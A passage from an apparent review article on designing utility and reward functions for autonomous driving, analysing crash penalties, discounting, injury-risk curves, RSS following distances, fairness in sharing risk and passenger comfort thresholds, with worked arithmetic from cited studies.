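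In LeTS-Drive, the 120-second limit stops the simulation but is not part of the task, and training discards any drive that reaches it. Knox and colleagues therefore had to assume the parked score of −120. With a limit of 60 seconds, the threshold would rise from 1.02 to 3.2 km per crash. With a limit of 30 seconds, staying parked would score −30 and a perfect trip −31.42, so the function would rank staying parked higher.

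The rules for ending a drive, or *termination conditions*, can have an even larger effect. The reward of Toromanoff and colleagues gives a stationary car 0.25 every tenth of a second when its target speed is 30 km/h. Staying parked scores only 25 because a rule ends the drive when the car stands still for no reason, and Knox and colleagues assume that this rule applies after ten seconds. Without it, the parked car's score would exceed the crash trajectory's 599 after four minutes and match the arrival's 1,200 after eight. The reward would then pass the check on crashing and parking, but only because it rewards the car for standing still.

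Discounting can also make a drive that ends in a crash score higher than staying parked. Suppose a function gives 1 for each metre and −10,000 for a crash, and a car drives at 10 metres per second for a minute before crashing. Undiscounted, the drive scores 600 − 10,000 = −9,400, below the parked car's 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the crash keeps about 0.2% of its weight and subtracts only 24, while the metres still add nearly 100, so the drive scores about 76. Discounting distorts the decision to brake less, because a crash five seconds away keeps about 60% of its weight, than it distorts choices made long before their consequences, such as setting out in thick fog.

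These examples show why Knox and colleagues count an incomplete description as a warning. A reader who knows only the reward function cannot work out whether it ranks a crash above staying parked. The CARLA paper doesn't state its time step, and its first author could say only that he suspected the discount factor was 0.99. For the highway reward, the first author didn't know the length of the route or how much simulated time each step took, so Knox and colleagues assumed one kilometre and 30 steps per second. If each step lasted a full second instead, the crash trajectory would score about 15, still above the parked car's 0, so even an error that large in the assumed step length would not change the ranking.

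A fully described reward can still be flawed. The CIRL paper was the only one of the ten to describe everything thoroughly, yet its reward scores the crash at 16,900. Knox and colleagues suspect that missing details and flawed rewards tend to go together, but they have not tested this. Full reporting is useful either way, because it lets readers of the CIRL paper find the error themselves.

### Two rewards from 2026

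Recent rewards can fail in the same way. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to drive in the MetaDrive simulator. The reward gives 1 per unit of forward distance and a small bonus for speed. It subtracts a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane, and 40 for crashing or leaving the road. If the unit is a metre, a well-centred car that crashes after about 40 metres does at least as well as a parked car, which scores 0, and one that crashes after 100 metres scores at least 60. The best version of the program averaged a return of 217 but completed only 49% of its drives.

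The paper gives the discount factor and the time limit in steps, but not the bonus for completing the route, so readers can't calculate the arrival score. The reward would still fail the order check, which uses only the crash and parked scores.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, train a planner on recorded drives and also test it on a full-size truck. Their reward applies to segments of 3.2 seconds, each with 32 steps. A collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, sets the score for the whole segment to −5. Otherwise, the score is the sum of the step rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If a step can earn at most 1, a perfect segment scores about 27.5 and standing still scores 0. Within one segment, the function therefore correctly ranks a crash below standing still, and standing still below perfect driving. But the crash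 penalty is only 5 / 27.5 ≈ 0.18 of the perfect score, so the function ranks moving above standing still until the chance of a crash reaches about 85%.

Over two segments, even the order is wrong, because a perfect segment followed by a crash scores 27.5 − 0.725 × 5 ≈ 23.9, where 0.725 is the discount after 32 steps, while staying parked scores 0. But a crash also cuts off all later reward, which makes it worse when good driving could have continued. Perfect driving without end would be worth 100, and standing still for one segment first would reduce that to about 72.5. If the alternative to driving now is this delay, the tolerated chance of a crash falls from 85% to about 26%.

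These figures are for training segments and can't be read as crashes per trip. The planner chooses how to continue a drive that has already begun, so it cannot choose to stay at home. Selim and colleagues also penalise the planner for departing from the recorded human driving, so it may drive much more cautiously than the reward alone would suggest. The arithmetic shows only that this reward could not serve as a utility function for whole drives.

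### When the car learns not to move

One practical argument for a low collision penalty is that a high one can stop a program from learning to drive. The program drives badly at first. If the penalty for a crash is 100,000 times the reward for a trip, the program may learn to stay parked, which is the better choice at its current skill. It then gets no more driving experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues describe this as getting stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

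In the commute example, an arrival is worth 20. For a beginner program that crashes on one trip in ten, driving has a higher expected utility than staying parked only if the crash penalty is below 0.9 × 20 / 0.1 = 180. That limit rises to about 20,000 when the program crashes on one trip in a thousand, and to about 2 million at one in 100,000. A penalty just under 180 would keep the beginner driving but give the skilled program almost no reason to become safer.

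For this reason, Knox and colleagues reject leniency as a property of the true utility function. The best penalty for learning changes as the learner improves, but a crash harms a pedestrian just as much. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well enough to make setting out worthwhile. Alternatively, designers can set the true penalty first, begin training with a much lighter one and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. This temporary leniency is a form of reward shaping, and it stops affecting which policy scores highest once the penalty reaches its true value. Experiments would have to show whether programs learn well under such a schedule. In the commute example, the penalty would have to rise about ten-thousandfold, from below 180 to around 2 million.

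Staying parked is not always a failure of training. People sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather because the chance of a crash is too high. Similarly, a utility function with a sensible indifference point ranks staying parked above driving when the car cannot yet drive safely enough. A developer who sees this result should improve the car's driving before lowering the crash penalty.

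## Measuring safety: harm, risk and who bears it

Even a well-chosen collision penalty is the same for every kind of crash. With the penalty of 1,000 from the commute example, a car loses 1,000 points whether it scrapes a parked car at 3 km/h or hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h. A fixed penalty also doesn't favor braking once the car can no longer avoid a collision, because the car loses as many points for hitting someone at 20 km/h as at 50.

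### From impact speed to injury

One remedy is to make the penalty grow with speed. The LeTS-Drive penalty rises with the square of the speed, which makes physical sense because a moving car's energy does too. It comes to about 1,190 for the scrape and 193,400 for the pedestrian, but the penalty for hitting an empty parked car at 50 km/h would also be 193,400. Other rewards base the penalty on who or what the car hits. This separates the pedestrian from the parked car, but the penalty is then the same for a nudge at walking pace as for a full-speed impact.

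An *injury-risk curve* combines both kinds of information. It gives the probability that a person suffers an injury of a stated severity, as a function of how violent the impact is for that person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, use such curves in a planner. They first calculate the sudden change of speed, Δv, that road user A undergoes in a collision with B:

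Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel, so the square root is the relative speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by only 2.4 km/h. In the scrape between two cars of equal mass, each car's speed changes by 1.5 km/h. The two collisions would therefore be almost equally mild by a safety measure based on the car's own change in speed.

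The second step converts Δv into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fit the coefficients to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle involved. H is the probability of at least one injury rated 3 ("serious") or higher on the six-point scale that trauma researchers use. With invented coefficients of c₀ = 5 and c₁ = 0.1 per km/h, and no area adjustment, the pedestrian's H is 0.44 at 50 km/h and 0.11 at 30 km/h. Braking from 50 to 30 km/h therefore reduces H by about three quarters, even if it is too late to prevent the collision.

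A single curve cannot distinguish a broken thigh from a death, because both count as "serious or worse". Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately decline to say which physical harm is worse. A complete utility function has to compare them, so it needs a curve and a weight for each level of severity. Economists often use money values for the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues' H also excludes property damage, which fits the earlier proposal to split the collision penalty. The scrape goes almost entirely into harm to objects and the owner's repair bill, and the pedestrian's injuries go into harm to people.

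### Harm done and risk taken

A utility function could score either the harm that occurs or the risk that the car takes. Geisslinger and colleagues define *risk* as R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do. A car that overtakes on a blind bend without meeting anyone has taken a risk but injured no one.

Suppose overtaking on the bend carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision that does 1 unit of harm. If the function scores realised harm, 999 of 1,000 drives score 0 and one scores −1, for an average of −0.001. If it scores risk, every drive scores −0.001, so the average is the same. Scoring both counts the danger twice and gives an average of −0.002. The redundant-attribute check is meant to detect this error.

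Expected utility therefore accounts for risk even when the function scores only realised harm. Scoring risk directly can expose reckless driving in a single drive, without waiting for a rare crash. But the score depends on the accuracy of the model that estimates the probability of a crash. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the model puts it at 1 in 100,000, the function undervalues the danger a hundredfold, and later crashes will not correct the score. Realised harm better defines what people care about, but a planner needs estimated risk because it has to choose a manoeuvre before the result is known.

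A risk score for a whole drive also needs a rule for combining risks. For each road user, Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value of p × H along the planned path instead of the sum, because the chance of hitting a cyclist at one instant depends on the chance a moment earlier. This works for a single manoeuvre, but over an entire drive ten close passes would score the same as one, so the function would have to add up the risks from separate encounters.

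### Following distance and near misses

Many rewards penalise dangerous situations as well as collisions. The most common way to identify these situations is *time to collision*, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car at 50 km/h is 20 metres behind one at 30 km/h, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. A typical reward subtracts a penalty when this time falls below a threshold. The penalty is either constant or increases as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision over headway (the time the rear car needs to cover the gap at its present speed), because a short headway does not always require an immediate response. But two cars travelling at 50 km/h with five metres between them have an infinite time to collision, although the rear car could hardly stop in time if the front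 one braked hard.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) covers this case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They ask how much room the rear car needs if the front car brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect, and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time before braking more gently:

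d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the response time and a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car at b_max or less. A negative result counts as zero. For two cars at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is

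6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 22.8 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds correctly whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to 9 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, it rises to 34.9 metres, which is too far apart for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning work on driving that used RSS, though *Balancing Progress and Safety* has since based a reward on it.

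Whether the utility function should penalise near misses depends on why they matter. They may predict injuries, or they may be bad in themselves because they frighten people. The two reasons apply to different events. If a car passes 30 centimetres behind a pedestrian who never notices, she suffers nothing, but the pass suggests that the car will eventually hit someone. A pedestrian who leaps out of the way of a car that would have stopped in time has a bad experience, even though he was never in danger.

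*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower car may feel that they are in considerable danger.

The fear a near miss causes is an outcome, and the inventory of attributes already has a row for it. The injuries that near misses predict should not be counted separately, because the expected harm already includes them. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty graded by severity with a continuous penalty for risky driving. This may work well as a training aid, but in the utility function itself it counts the same danger twice. Near misses may also be poor predictors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the usual relation between near-accidents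 and accidents holds in the rare, difficult cases.

### Counting by fault

RSS is also a theory of blame. A car on a motorway with other vehicles on every side cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it could rule out such situations only by staying off the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. They base the model on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A car that had to allow for anything other drivers might conceivably do would block traffic.

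That is a strong case for judging a manufacturer by at-fault collisions, but a weaker one for leaving other collisions out of the utility function. If a type of collision happens at the same rate whatever the car does, it lowers the expected utility of every driving policy equally and doesn't affect how they compare. The comparison depends only on collisions that the car can make more or less likely, and some of these are legally another person's fault.

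Suppose one driving policy brakes sharply at every shadow. Per million kilometres, it causes one at-fault collision, and other drivers hit it from behind nine times. A smoother policy causes two at-fault collisions and is hit from behind once. If all these collisions do similar harm, the smoother policy is much better, with three collisions instead of ten, but a utility function that counts only at-fault collisions ranks it lower. Such a function also gives a car no credit for avoiding a child who runs into the road. RSS is not based on fault alone, since one of its five rules requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

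Fault is also hard to assign. The rule that the rear car is to blame fails when the front car rolls backwards down a hill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, states that two cars driving towards each other in one lane share responsibility for avoiding a collision. A count of at-fault collisions would therefore have to assign each car a fraction of such a collision.

Geisslinger and colleagues propose a compromise in which fault reduces the weight of a person's risk without eliminating it. If a pedestrian who crosses illegally faces a risk of 0.02 and has a responsibility score of 0.3, the planner counts 0.014. The score must stay below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts. Drivers of heavy vehicles carry a small score however well they behave, because their vehicles' mass endangers others. The discount is meant partly to discourage people from stepping in front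 of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. Its weakness is that a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and both would suffer the same injury.

### Sharing risk among road users

Keeping further away from a cyclist may bring a car closer to oncoming traffic, so the passenger's risk rises as the cyclist's falls. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, and manufacturers have an incentive to build such cars. The cyclist bears some of that risk without choosing the car or benefiting from the trip.

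Their planner combines several principles for sharing risk. One minimises the average risk across all road users. Another minimises the differences between their risks. A third, which they trace to the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner takes a weighted sum of these and subtracts the discount for responsibility. A further principle sets a maximum acceptable risk, which the planner may exceed only if every available manoeuvre would exceed it.

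The principles can disagree, as in this invented choice between two ways of overtaking a cyclist:

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Average risk | 0.005 | 0.0055 |
| Difference in risk | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The close pass has the lower average risk and avoids the worst possible injury, while the wide pass shares the risk more equally. With equal weights, the totals are 0.413 for the close pass and 0.607 for the wide pass, so the planner selects the close pass, which has the lower total. The greatest possible harm determines this result because it does not account for how small the probabilities are. Geisslinger and colleagues compensate by raising that harm to a power. With a power of 10, the totals become 0.0131 and 0.0125 and the planner selects the wide pass, so in this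 example the exponent determines which person bears the risk.

Equal weights can also make an outcome score better when one person's risk rises and nobody else's falls. If the passenger's risk is 0.001 and the cyclist's is 0.005, the average and the difference add up to 0.007. Raising the passenger's risk to 0.005 does nothing for the cyclist, yet the sum falls to 0.005. The formulas imply that the weight on equality must be less than half the weight on average risk to prevent this, whatever the number of road users.

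Geisslinger and colleagues nevertheless used equal weights, as an example, when they tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, with a similar risk for the car itself. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants. In the simulated accidents, however, harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the test left out responsibility. The test shows that a planner can shift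 calculated risk, but it is weak evidence about injuries.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the criticism is that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add the objection that the planner calculates every risk from the automated car's point of view. A cyclist may be less able to predict the car's movements than the car is to predict the cyclist's, and a collision would hurt the cyclist more. They tested a planner that averages the risk estimates from both perspectives, using 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, it increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user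 by 8.4 to 22.3%. Using only the other road users' perspectives gave the worst overall result, because it endangered the car without consistently protecting anyone else much better. The other road users again did not react, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain those road users were about the car's movements.

Fairness in sharing risk is hard to express in a utility function that scores only harm that occurs. Suppose one policy exposes the same cyclist to a 1 in 100,000 risk of injury on each of ten mornings, and another exposes ten cyclists to that risk once each. Both policies have the same expected number of injuries and the same expected utility. A designer who thinks the second policy is fairer has to score the distribution of risk as well, or limit the risk to any one person.

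### Forced choices and ordinary driving

Public debate about risk and automated cars has focused on dilemmas in which the car must hit one person or another. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected 40 million answers to such dilemmas from 233 countries and territories, but it forced people to choose a side. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book on these dilemmas, describes a smaller study that also let people treat both sides equally. With that option, the share of people who wanted to save those of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

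Even the evidence that people prefer to save the larger group is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair cite the smaller study as showing that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer believes they reversed the figures. In his reading of the study's supplement, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives.

Germany's transport ministry set up an ethics commission in 2016, and the rules it published the following year put the protection of people above that of animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, the rules forbid any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though they allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It isn't clear whether they permit a utility function that adds up expected injuries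 and therefore steers away from five people towards one. Under another rule, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A utility function that simply sums injuries breaks this rule whenever hitting one bystander would save two passengers.

Dilemmas are useful tests of a utility function because any such function implies an answer to them, even if its designer never considered them. With a fixed penalty per collision, for instance, hitting one pedestrian counts the same as hitting a group of five. Paulo and Kirchmair defend dilemmas as a way to isolate a moral question from the confusion of real accidents. Hölzer objects that they leave out details that matter in practice, such as probabilities and degrees of injury, and that present sensors cannot reliably detect age or status, or always count the people ahead. He would make braking the default instead of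 swerving.

The larger objection is that cars constantly distribute risk, even when they face no dilemma. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an announcement of the Geisslinger planner by a Munich ethics institute, makes this point about routine decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep. If a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, and leaving more room lowers the chance of a serious injury from 3 to 2 in ten million per pass, the extra room prevents ten serious injuries a year, and the fleet might go that whole year without having to choose which of two pedestrians to hit.

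Someone still has to decide how much room to leave, because general principles do not specify a figure. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argue that current European rules are too abstract to constrain how automated cars choose their paths. In their view, manufacturers must then translate the rules into numbers themselves, which leaves private companies with ethical decisions that public authorities should make.

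## Measuring the value of the trip: progress, time and comfort

Leaving a cyclist more room costs the passenger a few seconds. A planner can weigh those seconds against the cyclist's risk only if the utility function puts a value on the passenger's trip. The obvious starting point is how far she gets. Knox and colleagues consider an attribute that adds up the fraction of the route covered in each time step:

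progress in one step = (distance left before the step − distance left after it) / length of the whole route

Over a completed trip the fractions add up to 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the total −1.)

Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both average 0.5, so the attribute ranks them equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second. The cars tie because every kilometre counts the same, so the expected score depends only on the average distance covered. Squaring the fraction would put them in the right order by lowering the first car's score to 0.25 and leaving the second's at 0.5. However, a trip that strands the passenger halfway would still score higher than one cancelled before setting out.

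A better attribute would score where the passenger gets out. Suppose arriving is worth 30, staying at home 0 and being left halfway −20. The first car then averages −20 and the second 15. Knox and colleagues suspect that the value is generally lowest far from both the pickup point and the destination. They also reject scoring arrival as a simple yes or no, because a drop-off 100 metres short of the office would then count the same as one on the motorway.

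The value of a drop-off point also depends on why the passenger is travelling. In Knox and colleagues' example, a passenger going to a drug store may need urgent medication or may want a snack. The car has the address but not the purpose of the trip. It could still roughly estimate that value from the remaining walk, the weather and the nearest bus stop, and passengers could choose to indicate that a trip is very important.

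### Distance, speed and arrival

Published rewards mostly use simpler measures. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found rewards for reaching the goal, distance travelled, speed and acceleration. One of the reviewed papers adds rewards at 40% and 60% of the route so that the learning program gets feedback before the car reaches its goal. Rewards for distance and speed give feedback at every step, but a car can earn both while driving away from its destination.

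Speed added up over equal time steps is proportional to distance, so a reward for speed is effectively a reward for distance. The CIRL reward, for example, gives 36,000 points for a kilometre at 60 km/h and the same at 30 km/h, where each step earns half as much but the trip has twice as many steps. Without discounting or a time limit, the total for a given distance is the same however long the passenger sits in the car. Rewarding a target speed can be worse. If each step at that speed earns a point, a detour earns more than the direct route because it lasts longer. Abouelazm and colleagues add that the target is usually a fixed number based on the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather.

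Some rewards instead measure the straight-line distance to the goal. If the destination is across a river and the only bridge is two kilometres upstream, the car loses points for driving to the bridge. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to measure distance along the road, which solves this problem but not the problem of the car that stops halfway.

### What a minute is worth

Time needs its own attribute. Transport economists have long tried to measure the *value of travel time*, which is how much people would pay to shorten a journey. They commonly infer it from choices between a faster option and a cheaper one. A commuter who pays a $4 toll to save 12 minutes values her time at $20 an hour or more.

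Valuing every minute at the same rate is still crude, because people also care about when they arrive. The patient policy in the commute example, which takes ten minutes on most mornings and sixteen on the rest, scores 18.2 on average, while a policy that always took twelve minutes would score 18. But an owner who must never be late has to allow sixteen minutes with the first policy and only twelve with the second, so she may well prefer the second despite its lower score. The function would have to count lateness as well as duration to reflect this preference.

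The value of a minute also depends on what the passenger can do with it. *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment* (Harmankaya, Brietzke et al., 2025) notes that consumers see being able to do other things during the ride as a key reason to adopt automated cars. Suppose the utility function subtracts 0.4 for each minute in which the passenger can work and 1 for each minute in which the car shakes too much to read. A smooth ten-minute ride then loses 4 and a rough eight-minute ride loses 8. With a fixed penalty of 1 per minute, the rough ride would score better unless a separate comfort penalty made up the difference. Estimates of the value of time from people who drive themselves may also include the effort of driving, which the passenger of an automated car is spared.

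### Thresholds for acceleration and jerk

The usual measures of a smooth ride are *acceleration*, the rate at which velocity changes, and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Acceleration here includes braking and the sideways pull in a bend. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at a steady 2 m/s² stops in about seven seconds. The jerk is 2 m/s³ if the braking builds up over one second and 10 m/s³ if it builds up over a fifth of a second.

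To find out how much of this people tolerate, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, put 23 university staff and students in a moving simulator with their eyes closed. Each participant felt 136 short pulses of motion, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s², and rated the discomfort of each with a number. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible". The table gives the highest acceleration a typical participant would place under each label, for smooth pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

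| Label | Forward, m/s² | Backward, m/s² | Sideways, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The forward and backward limits for "very bad" lie above the strongest pulse in the experiment, so they are extrapolations.

People in real cars accept harder braking than people in the simulator. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024), 36 people rode round a test track in an automated car that slowed for bends and signs. Braking peaked at 1.0 m/s² in two of the three driving styles and at 1.5 m/s² in the other. All three received average ratings above 6 out of 7, although 1.5 m/s² counts as "bad" in the simulator. *Balancing comfort and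 efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) reports a test-track study in which 41 people generally preferred braking at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s² to braking at 3.5 m/s², but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly.

Anticipation probably explains part of the gap. Participants in De Winkel and colleagues' study could not see what was coming, and said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. On the test track, people drove the same loop several times and knew where the car would brake. A simulator threshold may therefore be too strict for a passenger who watches the road, and a test-track threshold may be too lax for one who is asleep.

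Carlowitz and colleagues' finding about the pedestrian has two possible explanations. Passengers may dislike the jolt just as much but approve of the reason for it, in which case the function already accounts for the difference because it counts harm to the pedestrian. Or the jolt may bother them less, in which case the comfort penalty should depend on how much of the braking was avoidable. A car at 50 km/h that first sees a pedestrian 30 metres ahead has to brake at about 3.2 m/s² to stop in time, so braking at 3.5 m/s² exceeds what was necessary by 0.3 m/s². For a red light visible from 100 metres, about 1 m/s² would be enough, so the same braking exceeds what was necessary by 2.5 m/s².

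The evidence for penalising jerk is weaker than its popularity in reward functions suggests. In de Winkel and colleagues' simulator experiment, higher jerk went with slightly *less* discomfort on average, with twelve participants showing this pattern and six the opposite. This is probably because the pulses with high jerk were also shorter, and de Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that jerk makes discomfort worse. Earlier work reviewed by Horn and colleagues found that jerk affects comfort even more than acceleration does. A penalty for high jerk may still be right, but the simulator experiment doesn't show this, even though *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) cites it as support.

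### Comfort as a limit

The same 2025 reward limits acceleration to 4 m/s² for braking and 2 m/s² for speeding up. An international standard for adaptive cruise control allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed. De Winkel and colleagues point out that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values. Limits like these rule out extreme manoeuvres, but a car could stay within them and still give a ride that passengers dislike.

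Tighter limits on acceleration and jerk can make driving less safe. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving programs in a simulator built on recorded traffic and made it impossible for some of them to exceed set limits. One set of limits came from the extremes of observed human driving, and a stricter set came from what seated passengers tolerate.

| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached the goal | Collided |
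|---|---|---|
| none | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| extremes of human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| tolerance of seated passengers | 92.7% | 2.27% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that the unlimited program's low collision rate is partly an artefact, because the program avoided other cars with last-second swerves that no human driver would make. That may explain much of the first increase, but it can't explain the second, since both sets of limits lie within what human drivers do. A comfort limit that the car may never break therefore rules out some of the braking that prevents collisions. If discomfort is penalized instead, a large enough penalty for harm will outweigh the discomfort penalty in an emergency.

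### Vibration and motion sickness

Comfort has an international standard, ISO 2631, which covers vibration and shock. Its vibration method filters the acceleration by frequency and takes the root mean square, a kind of average. This suits the steady shaking of a rough road but gives little weight to brief events. Ignoring the filter, two seconds of braking at 2 m/s² in an otherwise smooth ten-minute ride give √(2² × 2 / 600) ≈ 0.12 m/s², the same as a faint tremor lasting the whole ride.

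When de Winkel and colleagues compared the standard with their participants' ratings, the vibration method explained about 24% of the variation for the typical participant. The standard's shock method, which is meant to predict damage to the spine, explained 61%, and their own model, built mainly on peak acceleration, explained 75%. Abouelazm and colleagues object that comfort under the standard varies with the passenger's age, height and length of exposure, which is impractical for a taxi because its passengers change constantly and it is sometimes empty.

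Motion sickness comes from slower movements, with a cycle of roughly two to ten seconds, such as those of stop-and-go traffic and winding roads. Researchers measure it by asking passengers to rate their symptoms during the ride, or estimate it from the motion with a dose:

dose = √(sum over the ride of (weighted acceleration)² × length of time step)

The weighting emphasises the low frequencies that cause motion sickness. Because the dose accumulates, a bend that is harmless in the first minute can make a passenger sick in the thirtieth. A reward calculated at each step must therefore depend on the dose accumulated so far.

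The same dose of motion affects people very differently. In Horn and colleagues' study, 15 of the 36 participants said they usually feel symptoms within five minutes when they read or use a phone on curved roads. Diels (2022), in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles*, objects that existing measurements leave out vision, anticipation and the passenger's posture, and that studies lack a common protocol. These omissions matter most for passengers who read or work during the trip, who were supposed to gain most from automation. Both activities provoke motion sickness, and even slight discomfort may spoil the benefit of the freed time.

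### When a smooth ride feels dangerous

Passengers can also be uncomfortable for reasons that no motion sensor would detect. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The driver has noticed the need to slow down and stops safely, but the passenger is afraid because, for a moment, they don't know whether the driver has noticed.

A car approaching a queue at 50 km/h can start braking 64 metres away at 1.5 m/s² or 48 metres away at 2 m/s². A measure of motion captures the slightly harder braking of the second option, but not the extra 1.2 seconds at full speed during which the passenger wonders whether the car has detected the queue. Horn and colleagues' participants described the sharpest braking style as starting "too late" more often than the single-step style. But braking can also start too early. In an earlier study that they review,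 people found a gradual stop with a peak deceleration of 0.81 m/s² too early, and less pleasant than a quicker one with a peak of 1.35 m/s².

Following distance also affects both safety and comfort. A car can tailgate smoothly and still make its passengers uneasy. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes research that counts both unwanted body movement and perceived outside risk, such as from following too closely, as sources of discomfort. Only one of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed included following distance under comfort.

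The utility function needs to measure how safe the passenger feels, and the alarm that near misses cause, separately from actual harm. A screen showing that the car has detected a queue ahead may remove a passenger's fear without changing the drive, while a passenger absorbed in her phone may feel no fear even when the car is tailgating.

### Ratings, repeat custom and requests

The simplest way to measure passengers' experience is to ask them for a rating after each ride. Knox and colleagues warn that people give biased reports of their own experience, and that a survey after every trip may be too disruptive. Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. Horn and colleagues found no significant difference between the average ratings of their three braking styles. But when participants ranked the styles, they placed the gentler of the two chauffeur-like styles first significantly more often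 than the sharper one. Asking passengers to compare rides may therefore reveal preferences that don't show up in ratings.

Interviews give reasons as well as scores, but usually from few people. *How Do Older Passengers of Automated Vehicles Experience Comfort on Road?* (2026) reports interviews with 27 people over 60 after a ride in Delft in a car that was presented as automated but secretly driven by a human. They commented on the driving style, the car's abilities and the surroundings. Their remarks about being driven by a machine reveal their expectations, but the driving they experienced was human.

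Knox and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour instead, such as whether passengers use the service again. This avoids asking people to predict their own choices, but people also return because a service is cheap or because the last bus has gone. Small differences in return rates are also hard to detect. If 80% of passengers return after riding with one version of the software and 81% after riding with another, an operator needs about 25,000 passengers per version to detect the difference reliably. Whether a passenger returns also depends on the whole service, so it can't show which moment of the ride went wrong.

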